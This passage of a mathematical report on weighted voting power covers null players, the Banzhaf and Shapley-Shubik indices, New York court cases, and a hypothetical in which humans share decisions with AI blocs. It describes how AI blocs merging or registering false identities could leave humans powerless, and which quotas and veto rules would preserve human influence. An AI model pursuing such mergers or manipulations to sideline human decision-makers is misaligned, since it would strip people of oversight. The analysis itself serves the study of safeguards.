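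The city used Banzhaf's index to defend this arrangement. It divided each board member's share of decisive votes by the square root of the number of people represented. The square root follows from assuming that citizens also vote at random, which means one person's chance of deciding an election falls much more slowly than the electorate grows. Using it reduces the sixfold population gap between Brooklyn and Staten Island to a factor of about two and a half. With the citywide members included, the city's measure of inequality came to 30.8 per cent, while the ordinary comparison of populations gave 78 per cent. For the boroughs alone, the ordinary comparison gave 132.9 per cent.

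The Court rejected the index and held the board unconstitutional. Justice White repeated the objections from 1971 and added that the calculation did not reflect how the board worked from day to day. He also argued that, however good the mathematics, the right to vote has value in itself, so a citizen is shortchanged if a district half the size of his elects as many representatives. White conceded that counting people might be an imperfect test of fair representation, but he thought measuring actual power in a legislature would be "a difficult and ever-changing task". Justice Blackmun observed that even 30.8 per cent was too much.

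None of this dealt with a null player, since every borough president on the Board of Estimate was pivotal for 24 of the 128 coalitions of the other members. But the Court's preferred remedy, districts of equal population with one vote per representative, does prevent null players at the level of individual seats. It makes all the representatives interchangeable, so none can be null unless all are.

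Spatt applied *Morris* to Nassau four years later. The county argued that the Supreme Court had rejected the index only as a measure of inequality, and had not considered a plan that weighted votes by population. The distinction was fair, since the borough presidents' votes had not been weighted at all, but Spatt thought it artificial. He compared the population per supervisor without regard to the weights, and found a deviation of 156 per cent. Few weighted plans could pass such a test, because their purpose is to let districts differ in size.

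The judge's other reasons are more persuasive. He found that most citizens could not understand the system, and that there was no good quota because Hempstead was so large. With a simple majority of 55, Hempstead's 58 votes would decide everything, and with 65, the representatives of most of the county's people could not pass anything alone. Banzhaf had written to the court that the county had misapplied his index, and that the distribution of power was unconstitutional even if the county had applied the index properly. The county changed its system in 1994 in response to the ruling, according to a later court opinion published by Leagle.

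### Random voting and personal influence

One objection in these cases is that the index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, an assumption that *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* also disputes. This is a serious problem for the figures in *Morris* and for the claim that Glen Cove had 1.92 per cent of the power in Nassau, but it does not affect North Hempstead's zero in the textbook game.

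The other objection is that representatives do more than vote. Pittoni quoted an earlier judge, Cardamone, on a plan that gave one legislator 45 votes and another 5. Cardamone asked whether the first could make nine times as many speeches and telephone calls, or have nine times as much power on a committee. If committees did not use the weights, a member with few votes could have influence there. A county commission reported in 1966 that weighted voting made debate less effective, because supervisors' influence depended on the weight of their votes instead of the quality of their ideas.

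This objection does apply to a null player. Fuld accepted that some legislators sway their colleagues through expertise, wealth or reputation, and he deliberately left such influence out of his test. With a quota of 58, a North Hempstead supervisor could have changed a result by persuading Oyster Bay's supervisor to change sides, even though his own vote never could. He would have needed arguments or favours other than his vote, since no colleague who understood the arithmetic would have traded anything for it.

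## How the number and size of AI blocs settle whether humans count

Glen Cove's vote in Nassau County could matter only when Hempstead's two supervisors disagreed. If humans share power with AI systems, whether their choice matters could likewise depend on the blocs around them. Suppose a few AI blocs, each one or more AI systems acting together, hold nearly all the weight in a decision, and humans hold the rest as a single player. The weight may be votes or anything else that adds up like votes. If a side needs more than half of the total to win, the sizes of the blocs determine how much weight humans need before their choice can change a result.

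### The near-tie criterion

Every decision splits the AI blocs into a larger side with weight L and a smaller side, possibly empty, with weight S. The humans have weight h. The larger side wins without the humans if it outweighs everyone else, which means L > S + h, or L − S > h. Humans therefore have some power if the two sides differ by h or less in at least one possible split, and otherwise they are null.

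If the difference is smaller than h, whichever side the humans join wins. If it is exactly h, the humans have less power, because they can block the larger side but cannot make the smaller one win. The larger side then has exactly half of the total weight, which is not a majority, so it needs the humans. The smaller side and the humans together have the other half, so they cannot win either. The small voter in the game with 50, 49 and 1 votes is in the same position. With whole-number weights, this can happen only if the total weight is even.

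A Canadian parliament shows how the criterion works. *Analysis of powers in voting systems*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the seats when Pierre Trudeau led the Liberals: 109 for his party, 107 for the Tories, 31 for the New Democrats and 17 for others. The closest possible split of the three main parties was the Liberals against the other two, 109 to 138. The 17 other members could not change any result, because they would have needed at least 29 seats to make up the difference.

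### Equal blocs

Suppose there are n AI blocs of equal weight, each with more weight than the humans. If n is even, the blocs can split into two equal halves, and the humans then decide the result however little weight they have. In any other split, one side has at least two more blocs than the other and wins without the humans. A coalition therefore wins exactly when it contains more than half of the n + 1 players. In a random ordering, the humans are pivotal only when they come in the middle, so their Shapley-Shubik index is 1/(n + 1), the same as each bloc's.

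If n is odd, one side always has at least one more bloc than the other. That extra bloc outweighs the humans, so they are null. HKUST gives examples for even and odd n. In [201; 100, 100, 100, 100, 1] any three of the five players win, while in [151; 100, 100, 100, 1] the last player is null.

| Equal AI blocs | Humans' Shapley-Shubik index | Humans' Penrose-Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
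| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 3/8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 5/16 |

If an equal bloc appears or disappears, humans go from having as much power as each bloc to having none, or the reverse. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2023) study such changes, where someone adds or deletes players to alter another player's power.

The favourable rows of the table depend on the blocs being almost exactly equal, above all when there are only two. With blocs of 50 and 50, humans with a weight of 1 have a third of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index. With 50 and 49 they have a sixth, because they can give a majority only to the larger bloc. With 50 and 48 they have none, because the larger bloc outweighs the other two players combined and so is a dictator. Whenever two blocs differ by more than the humans' weight, h, the larger is a dictator and the smaller is as powerless as the humans.

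The more votes a third player has, the wider the gap between the two larger players can be before the third loses its power. *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games* (Béal, Deschamps and colleagues, 2021) describes a joint council of three communes in Normandy from 1992 to 2005. Pont-Hébert had 7 seats, La Meauffe 5 and Rampan 3. The two larger communes differed by only 2 seats, so Rampan could give either of them a majority, and all three had equal power. French law bars any commune from holding more than half of the seats on such a council, so no commune can decide votes alone.

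With four blocs, humans can have no power even if no bloc is a dictator. If the blocs have 27, 24, 24 and 24 votes and the humans have 1, the closest the blocs can split is 51 to 48, so the humans' vote never changes the result. The largest bloc needs only one partner to win, and the other three can win together.

### Five unequal blocs

Real blocs are unlikely to be equal, and then the number of blocs no longer gives the answer. Take AI blocs of 34, 27, 19, 12 and 7, with humans at 1. The total is 100 and a majority is 51. The humans would be pivotal only if some of the blocs added up to exactly 50, and none do. The closest split is 53 to 46, which the blocs can form in three ways:

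- 34 and 19 against 27, 12 and 7
- 34, 12 and 7 against 27 and 19
- 27, 19 and 7 against 34 and 12

The difference is 7 each time, so humans count only from a weight of 7, if the blocs keep theirs:

| Human weight | Human share of the total | Coalitions of blocs for which humans are pivotal (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1.0% to 5.7% | 0 |
| 7 | 6.6% | 3 |
| 8 to 16 | 7.5% to 13.9% | 6 |

With a weight of 7, the humans can only complete the larger side's majority, so they are pivotal once in each of the three splits. With 8 or more, they can decide each split either way. Doubling their weight from 8 to 16 gives them no more power, because the next closest split, 58 to 41, has a difference of 17.

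While the humans are null players, the blocs have the same power as players with weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 who need 5 to win. The bloc with a weight of 7 has as much power as the bloc with a weight of 12, but the humans, with a weight of 6, have none.

### A null player has less than a quarter of the weight

A null player can hold more than five or six per cent of the weight. If one bloc has more than half the total weight, every other player is null, even one with 49 per cent. If no bloc has more than half, a null player always has less than a quarter.

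The proof starts from the fact that any player no heavier than a null player is also null. Suppose such a player could turn some losing coalition into a winning one. If the null player is in that coalition, removing it doesn't change either outcome. If the null player then joins in place of the other player, the coalition is at least as heavy as the winning one, so it also wins. That would make the null player pivotal, a contradiction. HKUST gives essentially this argument. Every player with power is therefore heavier than every null player.

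At least three players must have power. If only one did, it could win alone, so it would have more than half of the weight. If exactly two did, neither could win alone, and adding null players would not help, so each one together with all the null players would have at most half. The other would then have at least half. Since this applies to both, they would have all the weight, leaving none for the null player. At least three players are therefore heavier than the null player, so four times its weight is less than the total.

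No limit below a quarter would hold in every case. HKUST's example [51; 26, 26, 26, 22] has a null player with 22 per cent of the votes, and if three blocs have 1,001 votes each, humans are null with 1,000, or 24.98 per cent. Extra blocs do not necessarily help humans, because small blocs can be null too. But if there are n equal blocs and n is odd, the limit falls to 1/(n + 1) of the total, which is a sixth with five blocs and an eighth with seven.

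The limit also covers all null players combined, since uniting them creates one larger null player. The three powerless members of the textbook Nassau board, for example, had 21.7 per cent between them. Under simple majority, humans with a quarter of the weight or more can be null only if one AI bloc has an outright majority. Other quotas allow larger null players.

### Mergers and splits among the AI blocs

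A merger of two AI blocs cannot give power to humans who had none. The total weight and the majority needed stay the same, but the two blocs can no longer take opposite sides, so every split that remains possible was also possible before. If no split before the merger was close enough for the humans' votes to change the result, none is afterward.

A merger between AI blocs can take away humans' power even if no bloc ends up with a majority. If four blocs have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes and humans have 1, humans decide the result when the blocs with 40 and 10 oppose those with 30 and 20. If the blocs with 30 and 10 merge, the three remaining blocs have 40, 40 and 20 votes. The closest they can split is then 60 to 40, so the humans' vote can never change the result.

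However, humans who already have some power can gain from a merger. If three AI blocs hold 49, 25 and 25 votes and humans hold 1, humans are pivotal only when both blocs of 25 vote for a proposal and the bloc of 49 votes against it, so their Penrose-Banzhaf index is 1/8. If the two blocs of 25 merge, they always vote together, and the index doubles to 1/4.

Splitting a bloc, the reverse of a merger, can give humans power but can never take all of it away. Every earlier way of dividing the votes remains possible, because the two parts can still vote together, and new ways appear. In the five-bloc example, suppose the bloc of 34 divides into 30 and 4. The blocs of 27, 19 and 4 now total 50, one short of a majority, and so do those of 27, 12, 7 and 4. Humans with a weight of 1 can give either group a majority. Whether a split creates power depends on the sizes of the parts. In the earlier example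 of three blocs of 33 and a player with 1 vote, dividing one bloc into 17 and 16 gave that player power, but dividing it into 20 and 13 would not.

Whether blocs merge or split will depend on what they gain by it. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) analyse players who split their weight between two identities or absorb other players. On either of the standard indices, a player that splits in two can at most double its power, and it can lose most of it. Finding out whether a beneficial split exists is NP-hard. Absorbing another player always benefits the absorbing player on the Shapley-Shubik index. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, rescaled to add up to 1, it can reduce that player's power, but it is always beneficial when the absorbed player is the larger one.

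If blocs seek power as the Shapley-Shubik index measures it, they have a standing reason to absorb one another. Such mergers can leave humans with no power, but can never give power to humans who have none. Suppose there are four AI blocs with a weight of 25 each and humans have a weight of 1. All five players have an index of 1/5. If two of the blocs merge, their joint index rises from 2/5 to 1/2, and the humans' index falls to 1/6. If the merged bloc then absorbs a third, it becomes a dictator and the humans' index falls to 0.

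### United and divided humans

Humans might split into several factions whose weights add up to that of a united human bloc. If any faction is pivotal, the united bloc would be too. A pivotal faction turns some losing coalition into a winning one. If we remove any other human factions from that losing coalition, the remaining AI blocs still lose. If all the humans then join them, the new coalition has at least as much weight as the original winning one, so it wins.

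Conversely, null players stay null when they unite, as in Nassau, so a united human bloc is null exactly when every human faction is null. The 17 Canadian members outside the three main parties would have been null whether they acted together or separately.

A null human faction can still benefit from uniting with one that has power. With AI blocs of 48 and 44 and human factions of 7 and 1, the faction of 7 can give either bloc a majority, while the faction of 1 is never needed. If the two human factions unite, the smaller one may have a say in how their combined votes are used. Null humans gain nothing by uniting only with each other. They would need a partner that has power, such as an AI bloc that admits them as members. *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances* discusses cases in which a null player gains power by joining an alliance.

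### How often small bodies have a null player

*On the Likelihood of Dummy players in Weighted Majority Games* studies the probability of null players. Barthélémy and Martin (2020), in *Dummy players and the quota in weighted voting games*, extend this work to as many as 15 players and find that the probability depends heavily on the quota. It also depends on which weights one considers likely. To study average power, Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, make the common assumption that every division of the total weight is equally likely. For three players and a quota just above half, their formulas give a dictator in three cases out of four and three equally powerful players in the fourth.

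The same assumption gives the chance of a null player in larger bodies. With n players, each has more than half of the weight with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Two players cannot both have more than half, so the probability that some player has a majority is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. For four players this is 1/2. If nobody has a majority, the smallest of the four is null exactly when the two middle players can win together, that is, when the largest and smallest together have less than half.

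To find how often that happens, list the shares from largest to smallest. Boratyn and colleagues show that every such list is a mixture of a few extreme cases. For four players, these are one player with everything, two with half each, three with a third each and four with a quarter each. Let a, b, c and d be the proportions of the four cases in the mixture, with every mixture equally likely. The largest and smallest shares then add up to a + b/2 + c/3 + d/2. Since the four proportions add up to 1, this is less than a half exactly when c is more than three times a, which has probability 1/4. A null player therefore appears in half of the cases in which nobody has a majority. The calculation for five and six players is longer, because it has to go through each possible set of winning coalitions:

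| Players, including humans | Chance that somebody has more than half | Chance of a null player if nobody does | Chance of a null player overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 (75%) | 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) | 75% |
| 5 | 5/16 (31%) | 35/66 (53%) | 68% |
| 6 | 3/16 (19%) | 155/312 (50%) | 59% |

These figures measure how often at least one player is null, which is the same as how often the smallest player is null. They understate the risk for humans with a very small share, because the smallest of n random players has on average 1/n² of the weight, which is still about 6 per cent with four players and 3 per cent with six.

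### Why more blocs make a zero rare

Each additional AI bloc doubles the number of ways the blocs can split into two sides. Five blocs have 16 possible splits, ten have 512 and twenty have 524,288, including the split with every bloc on the same side. The difference in weight between the two sides always lies between zero and the blocs' total weight, so as the number of splits grows, the differences crowd closer together and some are likely to be very close to zero. Mathematicians call the search for the most even split number partitioning.

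A rough calculation shows how fast this happens. Suppose the blocs' weights are random in the same sense as before, and humans have h times the blocs' combined weight, where h is small. A group of k blocs has close to half of that weight, within the margin that humans can cover, with a probability of about h(n − 1)C(n − 2, k − 1)/2ⁿ⁻². Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding this up over all groups, and halving the sum because each split contains two groups, gives the average number of splits in which humans matter:

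h(n − 1)C(2n − 2, n − 1)/2ⁿ⁻¹.

If humans have 1 vote for every 100 that the blocs have, the results are:

| AI blocs | Possible splits | Average number in which humans matter | Humans' average Penrose-Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16 | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 512 | 8.5 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 12,809 | 2.4% |

The chance that humans have any power cannot exceed the average number of splits in which their vote decides the outcome. With five random blocs, humans with this weight therefore have no power in at least 82 per cent of cases, and with three blocs in about 97 per cent. With twenty blocs they almost always have some power.

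The number of blocs changes humans' average power much less than it changes their chance of having any. With two blocs, humans have a 1 per cent chance of a power index of 1/2 and otherwise have no power. With twenty, they almost certainly have some, but if every bloc voted by tossing a coin, humans would decide only about one vote in forty. If humans had one hundred-thousandth of the blocs' weight, they would still matter in about 13 of the possible splits among the twenty blocs, and would decide about one vote in 41,000.

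Older results suggest the same. Boratyn and colleagues cite a theorem, which goes back to Penrose, that with a quota of half and under certain technical conditions, the ratio between two players' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of players grows. In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz cite a similar result for the Shapley-Shubik index with random weights. Among many blocs of irregular size, humans with 1 per cent of the weight should have roughly 1 per cent of the power, which is better than none but may be of little practical use.

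All of this depends on the weights being irregular. With 21 equal blocs, humans are null if they hold less than 1/22 of the total weight, no matter how many ways the blocs can split. It also depends on no player being far larger than the rest. Gafni and colleagues give an example with 64,000 players of weight 1 and one player of weight 3,200, which is 1/21 of the total. If every player votes by coin toss, the small players almost always divide so evenly that the large one decides the result, and its Penrose-Banzhaf index is above 0.999. If humans were that large player, facing 64,000 AI systems that voted independently, they would decide nearly every vote with less than 5 per cent of the weight. If humans were one of the small players, they would not be null, but their vote would almost never change the result.

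## How the decision quota settles whether humans count

So far in this report, AI blocs and humans have needed only a simple majority, but many bodies set a higher quota for their most important decisions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), where richer member states cast more votes, usually decides by simple majority but requires 85 per cent of the votes for some major issues (Petróczy, 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*). Whether a higher quota protects small players depends on the exact number.

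### Five blocs at fifty quotas

Take again the AI blocs of 34, 27, 19, 12 and 7, with humans at 1. A new quota does not change the totals that the blocs can form. Humans are therefore pivotal at a given quota only if some group of blocs falls exactly one vote short of it. Between 51 and 100 this happens at 12 of the 50 quotas:

| Quota | Groups of blocs that are one vote short | Humans' Penrose-Banzhaf index | Humans' Shapley-Shubik index |
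|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 34+19; 34+12+7; 27+19+7 | 3/32 | 1/20 |
| 59 | 27+19+12 | 1/32 | 1/60 |
| 61 | 34+19+7 | 1/32 | 1/60 |
| 62 | 34+27 | 1/32 | 1/60 |
| 66 | 34+19+12; 27+19+12+7 | 2/32 | 1/20 |
| 69 | 34+27+7 | 1/32 | 1/60 |
| 73 | 34+19+12+7 | 1/32 | 1/30 |
| 74 | 34+27+12 | 1/32 | 1/60 |
| 81 | 34+27+19; 34+27+12+7 | 2/32 | 1/20 |
| 88 | 34+27+19+7 | 1/32 | 1/30 |
| 93 | 34+27+19+12 | 1/32 | 1/30 |
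| 100 | all five | 1/32 | 1/6 |

At the other 38 quotas, humans have no power. These include most of the quotas a drafter would be likely to pick: 60, 67 (two-thirds), 75, 80, the IMF's 85, and 90.

A two-thirds quota of 67 votes gives the bloc of 34 a veto, because everyone else has only 66. Humans gain nothing from this quota. Blocking a proposal takes 34 votes, so their one vote would matter only if some group of blocs had exactly 33, and none does.

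As the quota rises further, the other blocs gain vetoes in order of size: the bloc of 27 at 74, the bloc of 19 at 82, the bloc of 12 at 89 and the bloc of 7 at 94. From 94 to 99, every AI bloc has a veto and humans still have no power, since the five blocs have 99 votes and can pass anything they agree on. Humans gain a veto only at 100, which is more than the blocs' combined weight. Their Shapley-Shubik index then rises from zero to 1/6, the same as the 34-vote bloc's.

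A higher quota can also make larger players null. Under simple majority, a null player has less than a quarter of the weight unless somebody has an outright majority. In [67; 34, 34, 32], nobody can win alone, yet the player with 32 per cent is null, because the two larger players have 68 votes together and either of them has only 66 with the smallest. That is close to the maximum. Without a dictator, a null player has less than a third of the weight at any quota, because at least two players have power and each of them is heavier than the null player.

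### Choosing a quota that makes a player null

If somebody could choose the quota in order to shut out a particular player, would a suitable number always exist? Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues, in *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, give an exact condition. List the other players from lightest to heaviest, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. A player of weight h has some power at every quota if and only if, for each player t in the list,

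wₜ − (w₁ + … + wₜ₋₁) ≤ h.

In words, no player may outweigh all the lighter ones together by more than h.

Suppose the condition fails for some player t, and set the quota at wₜ. Player t and every heavier player can each win alone, while the lighter players together lose even if the player of weight h joins them. A coalition therefore wins exactly when it contains player t or a heavier player, so the player of weight h is null.

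If the condition holds, the totals that the other players can form never have a gap wider than h. We can show this by adding those players one at a time. Before player t joins, the totals run from 0 to w₁ + … + wₜ₋₁. Player t adds a second copy of these totals, shifted up by wₜ. Under the condition, the second copy starts at most h above the end of the first, so no gap wider than h appears. Wherever the quota lies, some coalition's total therefore falls short of it by h or less, and the player with weight h is pivotal for that coalition.

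For the five blocs, the largest difference in the condition is 7, the full weight of the smallest bloc, since there are no lighter blocs to subtract. Humans would therefore need a weight of 7 to be safe from every quota. With less, a quota of 7 makes them null, since any bloc can then pass a proposal alone. Nobody would choose so low a quota, because opposing sides could both win, but it has a counterpart above half. Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, note that with whole-number weights and a total of W, a player's index is the same at quota q as at W + 1 − q. The counterpart of 7 is 94, the lowest quota at which every AI bloc has a veto.

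If humans have less voting weight than every AI bloc, there is always some quota that leaves them with no power. Luxembourg was in this position in the 1958 EEC Council, where it had 1 vote and every other state had at least 2. If it had held 2 votes, no quota could have left it powerless.

Once the weights are sorted, testing whether a harmful quota exists takes only one addition and one comparison per player. This is surprising, because checking whether a player is null at a particular quota is NP-hard, by a proof that Aziz cites.

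Deciding which of two quotas gives a player more power is harder still. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that, even when the quotas differ by only 1, this problem is complete for PP, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be considerably harder than NP. They suggest that this difficulty could be a barrier to manipulation, but note that the indices are quick to compute when the weights are small whole numbers. With six players, anybody can list the coalitions by hand.

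Zick and colleagues show that setting the quota at a player's own weight, or at the quota above half that gives the same index, maximises the player's Shapley-Shubik index. For humans with a weight of 1, these quotas are 1 and 100, so no quota gives them a higher index than unanimity does. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that changing the quota cannot move the index of the smallest of n players by more than 1/n. With humans and five AI blocs, n is 6, and the humans' index ranges from 0 to 1/6 depending on the quota.

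Changing the quota by one within that range can determine whether humans have any power. They are null at a quota of 53, have an index of 1/20 at 54, and are null again at 55. The later journal version, *Manipulating the quota in weighted voting games* (2012), also found in experiments that small changes in the quota can have large effects on a player's power.

### How common null players are at different quotas

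Barthélémy and Martin also derive the quotas that make a null player least likely. The quota's strong effect is easy to reproduce for three players if every division of the weight is equally likely.

Let Q be the quota as a share of the total and let r = 1 − Q. Any player with more than r has a veto. With three players there are two ways to get a null player. One player may reach the quota alone, which has probability 3r². Or exactly two players may have vetoes, in which case they win together and do not need the third. This has probability 3(1 − 2r)² − 3(1 − 3r)², where the last term drops out if r is more than a third. For quotas of two-thirds and above, the sum simplifies to 6r(1 − 2r). A similar but longer calculation covers four players:

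| Quota | 3 players: chance of a null player | 3 players: chance if nobody wins alone | 4 players: chance of a null player | 4 players: chance if nobody wins alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 23% | 61% | 47% |
| 66.7% | 67% | 50% | 59% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 69% | 59% | 57% |
| 80% | 72% | 68% | 64% | 63% |
| 90% | 48% | 46% | 65% | 65% |
| 95% | 27% | 26% | 45% | 45% |
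| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A higher quota makes a dictator less likely, but it also gives some players vetoes, which can turn others into null players, whose votes never change the outcome. With three players, this second effect is so strong that a null player is as likely at a quota of 75 per cent as under simple majority. The probability of a null player approaches zero only when the quota is so high that even the smallest player probably has a veto. Humans with a very small share of the votes would therefore be among the last to benefit from a higher quota.

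Many bodies choose a quota for other reasons, and a quota that suits the members as a whole need not suit the smallest. Petróczy calculates that among the IMF's 191 members, a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent would bring power closest to voting weight. The answer depends slightly on how one measures the distance. Two of her measures add up the differences between weight and power, one using absolute values and the other squares, so a player with 1 per cent of the weight and no power hardly affects them. A third takes the largest ratio between any member's weight and its power, in either direction. A single null player would make that ratio infinite, so it detects such players much better than the percentage-point gaps that the New York courts accepted in the Nassau case.

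### Rules that prevent null players

A drafter who wanted to guarantee humans some power could require unanimity, give humans a veto of their own, or add a condition on the number of players in favour. For the five blocs and humans, with 51 votes as the basic quota, the effects are:

| Rule | Coalitions for which humans are pivotal (of 32) | Penrose-Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
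| 51 votes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 votes from at least 3 players | 2 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 51 votes from at least 4 players | 8 | 1/4 | 2/15 |
| 51 votes from at least 5 players | 5 | 5/32 | 1/6 |
| 51 votes, including the humans' | 16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1/32 | 1/6 |

**Unanimity** gives humans a veto whatever the weights are, but it gives every AI bloc one too. If all six players voted by coin toss, only one proposal in 64 would pass. Humans could stop any change but could not get anything that even the smallest bloc opposed. A veto also favours whatever happens when nothing passes, so it does little for humans if they are the ones who need a decision.

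A very high percentage quota is riskier for humans than a unanimity rule. A quota of 99.5 per cent gives humans a veto while they have 1 per cent of the weight, but not once their share drops to 0.4 per cent. The United States has this kind of veto over IMF decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) cites an older figure of 17.5 per cent for the US share of the votes among the executive directors, which left the others with only 82.5 per cent. If the US share fell below 15 per cent, the country would lose its veto even if the rule stayed the same.

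**A reserved veto** works whatever share of the votes humans hold, and at any quota that some coalition including humans can reach. Under the 51-vote rule, humans would be pivotal whenever the blocs in favour had at least 50 votes, which is half of all cases. No AI bloc would have a veto, so decisions would remain possible. Written as a weighted game, the same rule is [150; 34, 27, 19, 12, 7, 100], which gives humans just over half of all the votes. A small player's veto can therefore look grossly unfair when a drafter writes it into the weights.

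De Raaij and colleagues describe a real case of such weights in Ontario County, New York. To meet the test that New York's highest court set in *Iannucci*, the county needed weights that made each supervisor's share of Banzhaf power match the share of the population they represent, and it commissioned one of the researchers to calculate them for its 21 seats. For votes that need three-quarters of the weight, the calculation gave the town of Victor 26.5 per cent, although it has 14.1 per cent of the people. Because this is more than a quarter, Victor's supervisor can block such a vote alone. Yet Victor's share of Banzhaf power was almost exactly its share of the population, because the index gives no special credit for a veto.

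The index treats yes and no as equally likely, so at a high quota it depends on rare divisions in which the yes votes far exceed half of the total. De Raaij and colleagues propose that each player instead vote yes with a probability equal to the quota. The choice of probability makes a great difference to a veto player. Under unanimity, humans decide the result whenever all five blocs vote yes. The chance of that is 1/32, or 3 per cent, if each bloc votes yes with probability 1/2, and 59 per cent if the probability is 0.9.

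**A condition on the number of players** gives a powerless player power only if some group has enough weight but is one member short. In the EEC Council, which had a four-state condition, the three large states had exactly the 12 votes needed. With five AI blocs and a quota of 51, requiring three players makes humans pivotal for two coalitions, the bloc of 34 with the bloc of 27 and the bloc of 34 with the bloc of 19. With a quota of 67, requiring three players would not help humans, because no two blocs have even 66 votes. Requiring four would still help, because three groups of three blocs have enough weight.

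The condition also depends on who counts as a player. Blocs could defeat it by splitting into false identities, a manipulation Aziz and colleagues study. If the blocs of 34 and 27 each registered as two members, together they would have 61 votes and four members, and would no longer need anyone else. If every bloc could register as four members, humans would be null players again. The condition is safer where members are hard to create. For example, Petróczy mentions a proposal for the IMF to require a majority of member states as well as of votes, and a large state cannot easily split into several.

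### When nobody knows the quota in advance

All these results depend on everyone knowing the quota. Suppose instead that each whole number from 1 to 100 is equally likely to be the quota. A player's expected Shapley-Shubik index then equals its share of the weight, so the humans' expected index is 1 per cent.

To prove this, take any ordering of the players, and let T be the total weight of those who come before a player of weight h. That player brings the total up to the quota if the quota is any whole number from T + 1 to T + h. These are h of the W possible quotas, whatever T is. The player is therefore pivotal with probability h/W in every ordering, and also on average over all orderings.

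Quotas from 1 to 50 mirror those from 51 to 100, so the average Shapley-Shubik index over the upper half should also be 1 per cent. The table of quotas confirms this. Its twelve positive indices add up to exactly 1/2, and dividing by the 50 quotas gives 1/100. Unanimity alone contributes a third of the sum.

Krysowski (2013), in *Strictly proportional random voting mechanisms without dummy voters*, credits the result to a 1962 paper by Shapley. The same argument works for the Penrose-Banzhaf index, because for any coalition of the others the player is pivotal at h of the W quotas. It fails if one rescales the index so that the players' values add up to 1 at each quota. In Krysowski's example, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and quotas from 6 to 10, the smallest player's average is then 11.2 per cent instead of its 10 per cent share of the weight.

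In the five-bloc example, the expected value of humans' power is 1 per cent, but no single quota gives them that amount. They have no power at 76 per cent of the quotas between 51 and 100, and more than their share at the rest. Zick, in *On Random Quotas and Proportional Representation in Weighted Voting Games*, finds that power is close to proportional at many individual quotas, but he assumes particular distributions of weights.

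Equal AI blocs would make the contrast even greater. With five blocs of 20 and humans at 1, every coalition of blocs has a weight that is a multiple of 20, so among quotas above half, humans have power only at 61, 81 and 101. At 61 they are pivotal for 10 of the 32 coalitions of blocs and have as much power as any bloc. Over all quotas above half, they are pivotal 16 times, the same total as with the irregular blocs, which spread it over more quotas.

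Oren, Filmus and colleagues find a similar pattern in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, among parties that receive nearly equal numbers of votes in a random election. For most quotas, the parties almost certainly have equal power. But when the quota is near a small multiple of the average party's weight, the weakest party's expected power index is only about half of an equal share.

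If a body drew its quota by lot, humans would be null in most draws. Krysowski quotes an objection by Manfred Holler and Stefan Napel that the body could just as well pick a dictator at random, with each player's chance equal to its share. Humans would then decide one issue in a hundred and have no say on the others, but their expected power would again be 1 per cent.

Krysowski's own scheme picks one player at random, and a proposal then needs the support of that player and at least one other. No draw leaves a null player, but with six players nobody's Shapley-Shubik index can fall below 1/30. Humans with 1 per cent of the weight would therefore get more than three times their proportional share of power.

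The case is different when the quota is already fixed but the blocs do not know what it is. Humans then either have power or do not, and the uncertainty affects only how the blocs should treat them before learning the quota. If every quota from 1 to 100 is equally likely, a coalition with 60 votes has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and adding the humans' one vote raises it to 61 per cent, so the blocs have a small reason to want human support.

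A little uncertainty about the quota may not be enough to give humans power. If the blocs know only that the quota is between 94 and 99, they still know that humans are null. But with these five blocs, any seven consecutive quotas between 51 and 100 include at least one at which humans are pivotal. This follows from the condition in Zuckerman and colleagues, since the blocs' totals have no gap wider than 7.

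### Contests that the weaker side can win

In a struggle without an agreed voting rule, the heavier side may be likely to win but not certain to. Economists often describe this with a contest function, in which a side of strength a beats a side of strength d with probability

aᵏ / (aᵏ + dᵏ).

The exponent k sets how much an advantage in strength counts. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) uses this function for fights within a group of three rulers, where the losers are removed from power. As k grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win, which is the case a voting rule describes.

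The function is closely related to the random quota. If k is 1 and every player takes a side, a side with 60 of 100 units of strength has a 60 per cent chance of winning, as it would if the quota were equally likely to be any number up to 100. A larger k has the same effect as a random quota that is more likely to be close to half the total.

Suppose two AI blocs of 33 fight a third bloc of 33, and humans with a strength of 1 can join the weaker side. In a vote humans would be null here. The next table shows how much they change the stronger side's chance of winning, and compares this with an even fight between two blocs of 50:

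| k | 66 against 33 | 66 against 34, with humans on the weaker side | 51 against 50, chance of the side that humans join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.0% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 99.90% | 99.87% | 54.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 87.9% |
| Stronger side always wins | 100% | 100% | 100% |

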